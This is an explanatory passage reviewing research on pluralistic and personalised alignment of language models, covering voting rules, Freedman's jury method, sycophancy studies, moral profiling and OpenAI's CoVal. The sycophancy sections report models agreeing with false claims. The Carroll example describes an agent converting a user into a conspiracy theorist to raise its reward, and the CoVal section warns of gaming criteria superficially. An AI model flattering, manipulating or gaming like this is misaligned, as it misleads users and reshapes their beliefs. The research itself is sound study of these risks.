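*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, argues for letting people personalise language models within limits set by policy. People want different things, so no single way of behaving suits everyone, and nobody gains from forcing a gentle tone on someone who dislikes it. Limits are needed because personalisation can also reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see. But somebody has to choose the cut-off of 20 and decide whose ratings count towards it, which brings back the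 problem of combining people's views.

Halpern and colleagues want developers to address that problem by explicitly choosing a fair rule for combining people's judgements. Their best argument is that training on pooled comparisons is already a vote, usually under a rule that nobody chose. An explicit rule can also give the neighbours a say. But no voting rule has every desirable property, and even a fair vote on how bluntly the robot speaks to its owner would overrule her without benefiting anyone.

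Written principles are another option. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathers principles from the public through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and trains a language model to follow them. Companies also write their own, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People can read a principle and object to it, and the people who write it can consider effects that raters don't see. For example, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) notes that people who judge one answer at a time may not think about large-scale political persuasion.

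Halpern and colleagues reply that writing a constitution also means combining people's views, about principles rather than answers, and that somebody must still use discretion when principles conflict. Principles also need interpreting. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in very different ways.

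These positions can be combined. A group can vote on limits and write them down as principles, and each person's ratings can determine what happens within those limits. The hardest disagreement is over which actions should be left to the individual, and ratings alone can't resolve it.

### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

A collective rule can also go out of date. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built advanced AI in 1956 and given it the values of the time. People today would find those values repressive, but the system might still be enforcing them. Repeating the whole training process whenever opinions change would be expensive, so Freedman proposes a cheaper three-stage method.

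1. The developer learns shared reward features and each rater's weights, which together give every rater a personal reward model.
2. Some of these reward models form a jury. A language model writes several possible answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees. Freedman calls this democratic filtering.
3. Later, the developer asks new people some of the original questions and fits only their weights, so that they can join the jury.

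Freedman tested the method on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The features were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Each possible answer had a score from −2 to 2 on every concern. Freedman chose the typical weights for each century by hand and added random variation between jurors.

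One practice question was whether the law should punish blasphemy. One answer was that it should, because blasphemy brings God's wrath on the whole realm. This answer scored −1 for care, 1 for proportionality, 1 for authority and 2 for purity. A typical 16th-century traditionalist has weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2 on these concerns, so the answer's reward is −0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.9. For a typical 21st-century progressive, whose weights are 1.2, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, the reward is −2.6.

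The fitted reward models ordered 86 to 91 percent of new answer pairs the same way as the jurors' true weights. Juries of 30 then voted on ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman compared Borda and Copeland with plurality, which counts only first choices, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices.

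The choice of voting rule mattered most when jurors disagreed most. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but juries drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, the mixed juries most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and the 20th-century jury's favourite under Borda and Copeland.

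The test shows that the stages work together, but not that the method can follow real moral change. No real people took part, and the differences between the centuries came from weights Freedman chose. The jurors also had values but no beliefs about the world. Real opinions on witchcraft changed partly because people stopped believing in witches, but the 20th-century jury chose the same answer about witchcraft as the 16th-century jury under every rule.

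Freedman also proved a limit on how far a jury's values can lag behind the population's. Suppose the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by at most δ per round. Then

distance ≤ fitting error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The last term is the error from keeping older jurors. With five rounds, jurors are between zero and four rounds old, or two on average, so this term is 2δ. Keeping jurors for longer makes the jury larger, which reduces the sampling error but increases the lag. All distances are measured in the shared features, so the bound doesn't include the error that results if people begin to care about something those features can't represent.

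The jury votes on every answer, so a developer who wanted users to decide matters such as tone would have to exempt those matters from the vote. Freedman warns that if developers choose the jurors, questions and voting rule without public input, a process that looks democratic could hide unrepresentative results.

### Flattery

Even when an answer affects mainly the user, her ratings may be a poor guide to what is good for her, because people like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured only inappropriate agreement, such as accepting a false claim. They sent 3,298 messages from invented users to 14 language models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by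 an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, both since superseded. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that even basic demographic information made models more open to the user's opinion in a debate. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase in sycophancy from user information in GPT 5.1. It also points out that a model can consider how users see themselves and still give them constructive criticism.

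These studies gave models descriptions of users, whereas *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on people's own ratings. The researchers brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier and asked them to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everybody's ratings together, and another had also learned a separate description of each person. These two models were half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale than the others, and participants rated sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers allowed for length.

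Pooling people's ratings doesn't prevent flattery, because the group rewards it too. Participants rated the personalised model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, which suggests that limiting personalisation would make ordinary conversations only slightly worse for users.

Whether ratings reward flattery depends on who gives them and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at comparisons in which the user had made an invalid moral claim. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

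Rewarding a value can also accidentally reward flattery. The same researchers had Claude write marking schemes for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". Small models trained on 20 such schemes agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, versus 36.9 percent for models trained on schemes favouring the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked values likely to show this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Still, a developer who collects ratings for compassion should check whether raters are treating agreement as compassion.

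### Profiling

A person's ratings of moral questions can reveal things they would not choose to disclose. Freedman's method estimates how much weight each juror gives to authority, loyalty and purity. For simulated jurors, 20 comparisons were enough for a rough estimate, though real people would probably need to answer more. A company that stores these weights has a moral profile of each user.

People who agree to rate answers may not expect that a developer could use their ratings to infer characteristics they would rather keep private. Participants in PRISM-X gave methods that use ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Inferring psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable methods. Asking for consent to collect ratings is therefore not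 enough, and a limit on personalisation should also cover what a developer may infer from those ratings.

### Values that change

A person's values can change, and the AI system may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) writes the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′ as R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ, so the same action can have a different reward before and after the change.

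In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him, because that totals −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 over ten rounds.

If Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, using only his original ratings avoids rewarding the agent for getting him interested. But if he already believes in them, the agent will keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A reward model that is never updated after training carries this risk, while one that keeps learning from new ratings may reward the agent for changing the user.

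"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each could either encourage influence that people would object to or make the agent so cautious that it often did nothing. The mathematics can't separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers could describe harmful influence or somebody who hated their first piano lessons and later loved playing. Freedman's jury has the same problem. It follows changes in people's values whatever caused them, so it could adopt opinions that the AI system had spread.

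*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had personal information from a survey, and the third's had no personal information. Afterwards, participants found it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Personalisation didn't increase these shifts, and it didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept its impossible suggestions more often. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much attitudes would have changed without one. Five days is also too short to rule out slower effects of personalisation.

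Evidence on how long people's values last is mixed. In PRISM-X, 92 percent of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent. Rereading their own statements may have encouraged them to agree, and nearly half chose to edit what they had written. Many teams that OpenAI funded to collect public opinion found that it changed often, even from day to day. Some of that change may be the same noise that appears when people rate an action twice, so a developer who updates a reward model after every survey could be fitting it to noise.

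### What has OpenAI done with public ratings?

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's collection of public value judgements. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. They then rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. One criterion for answering a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women was to warn about the legal risks.

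For each criterion it meets, an answer earns points equal to the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that only its writer saw and rated 10 is worth 10 × 1 = 10 points, so one person's strong view can count as much as the moderate view of 16 people. A shorter version of the data keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the group's dominant views.

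In a test with 982 people and new answers to 140 prompts, individuals chose the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60 percent of the time, and the scores matched the group's overall order for about 75 percent of pairs. The scores predict the group's preferences better than they predict any one person's.

OpenAI had already used the participants' rankings to review its Model Spec. When a language model ranked the answers according to the Spec, its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI treated the public's rankings as advice and made the final decisions itself. It adopted some of the suggested changes, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible.

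OpenAI has not reported training a deployed model on CoVal. Hitzig and colleagues describe it as mainly a "diagnostic and research tool" and warn that a model trained to maximise the score might write long answers that satisfy the criteria only superficially. Public judgements may still have influenced deployed models through the changes to the Model Spec.
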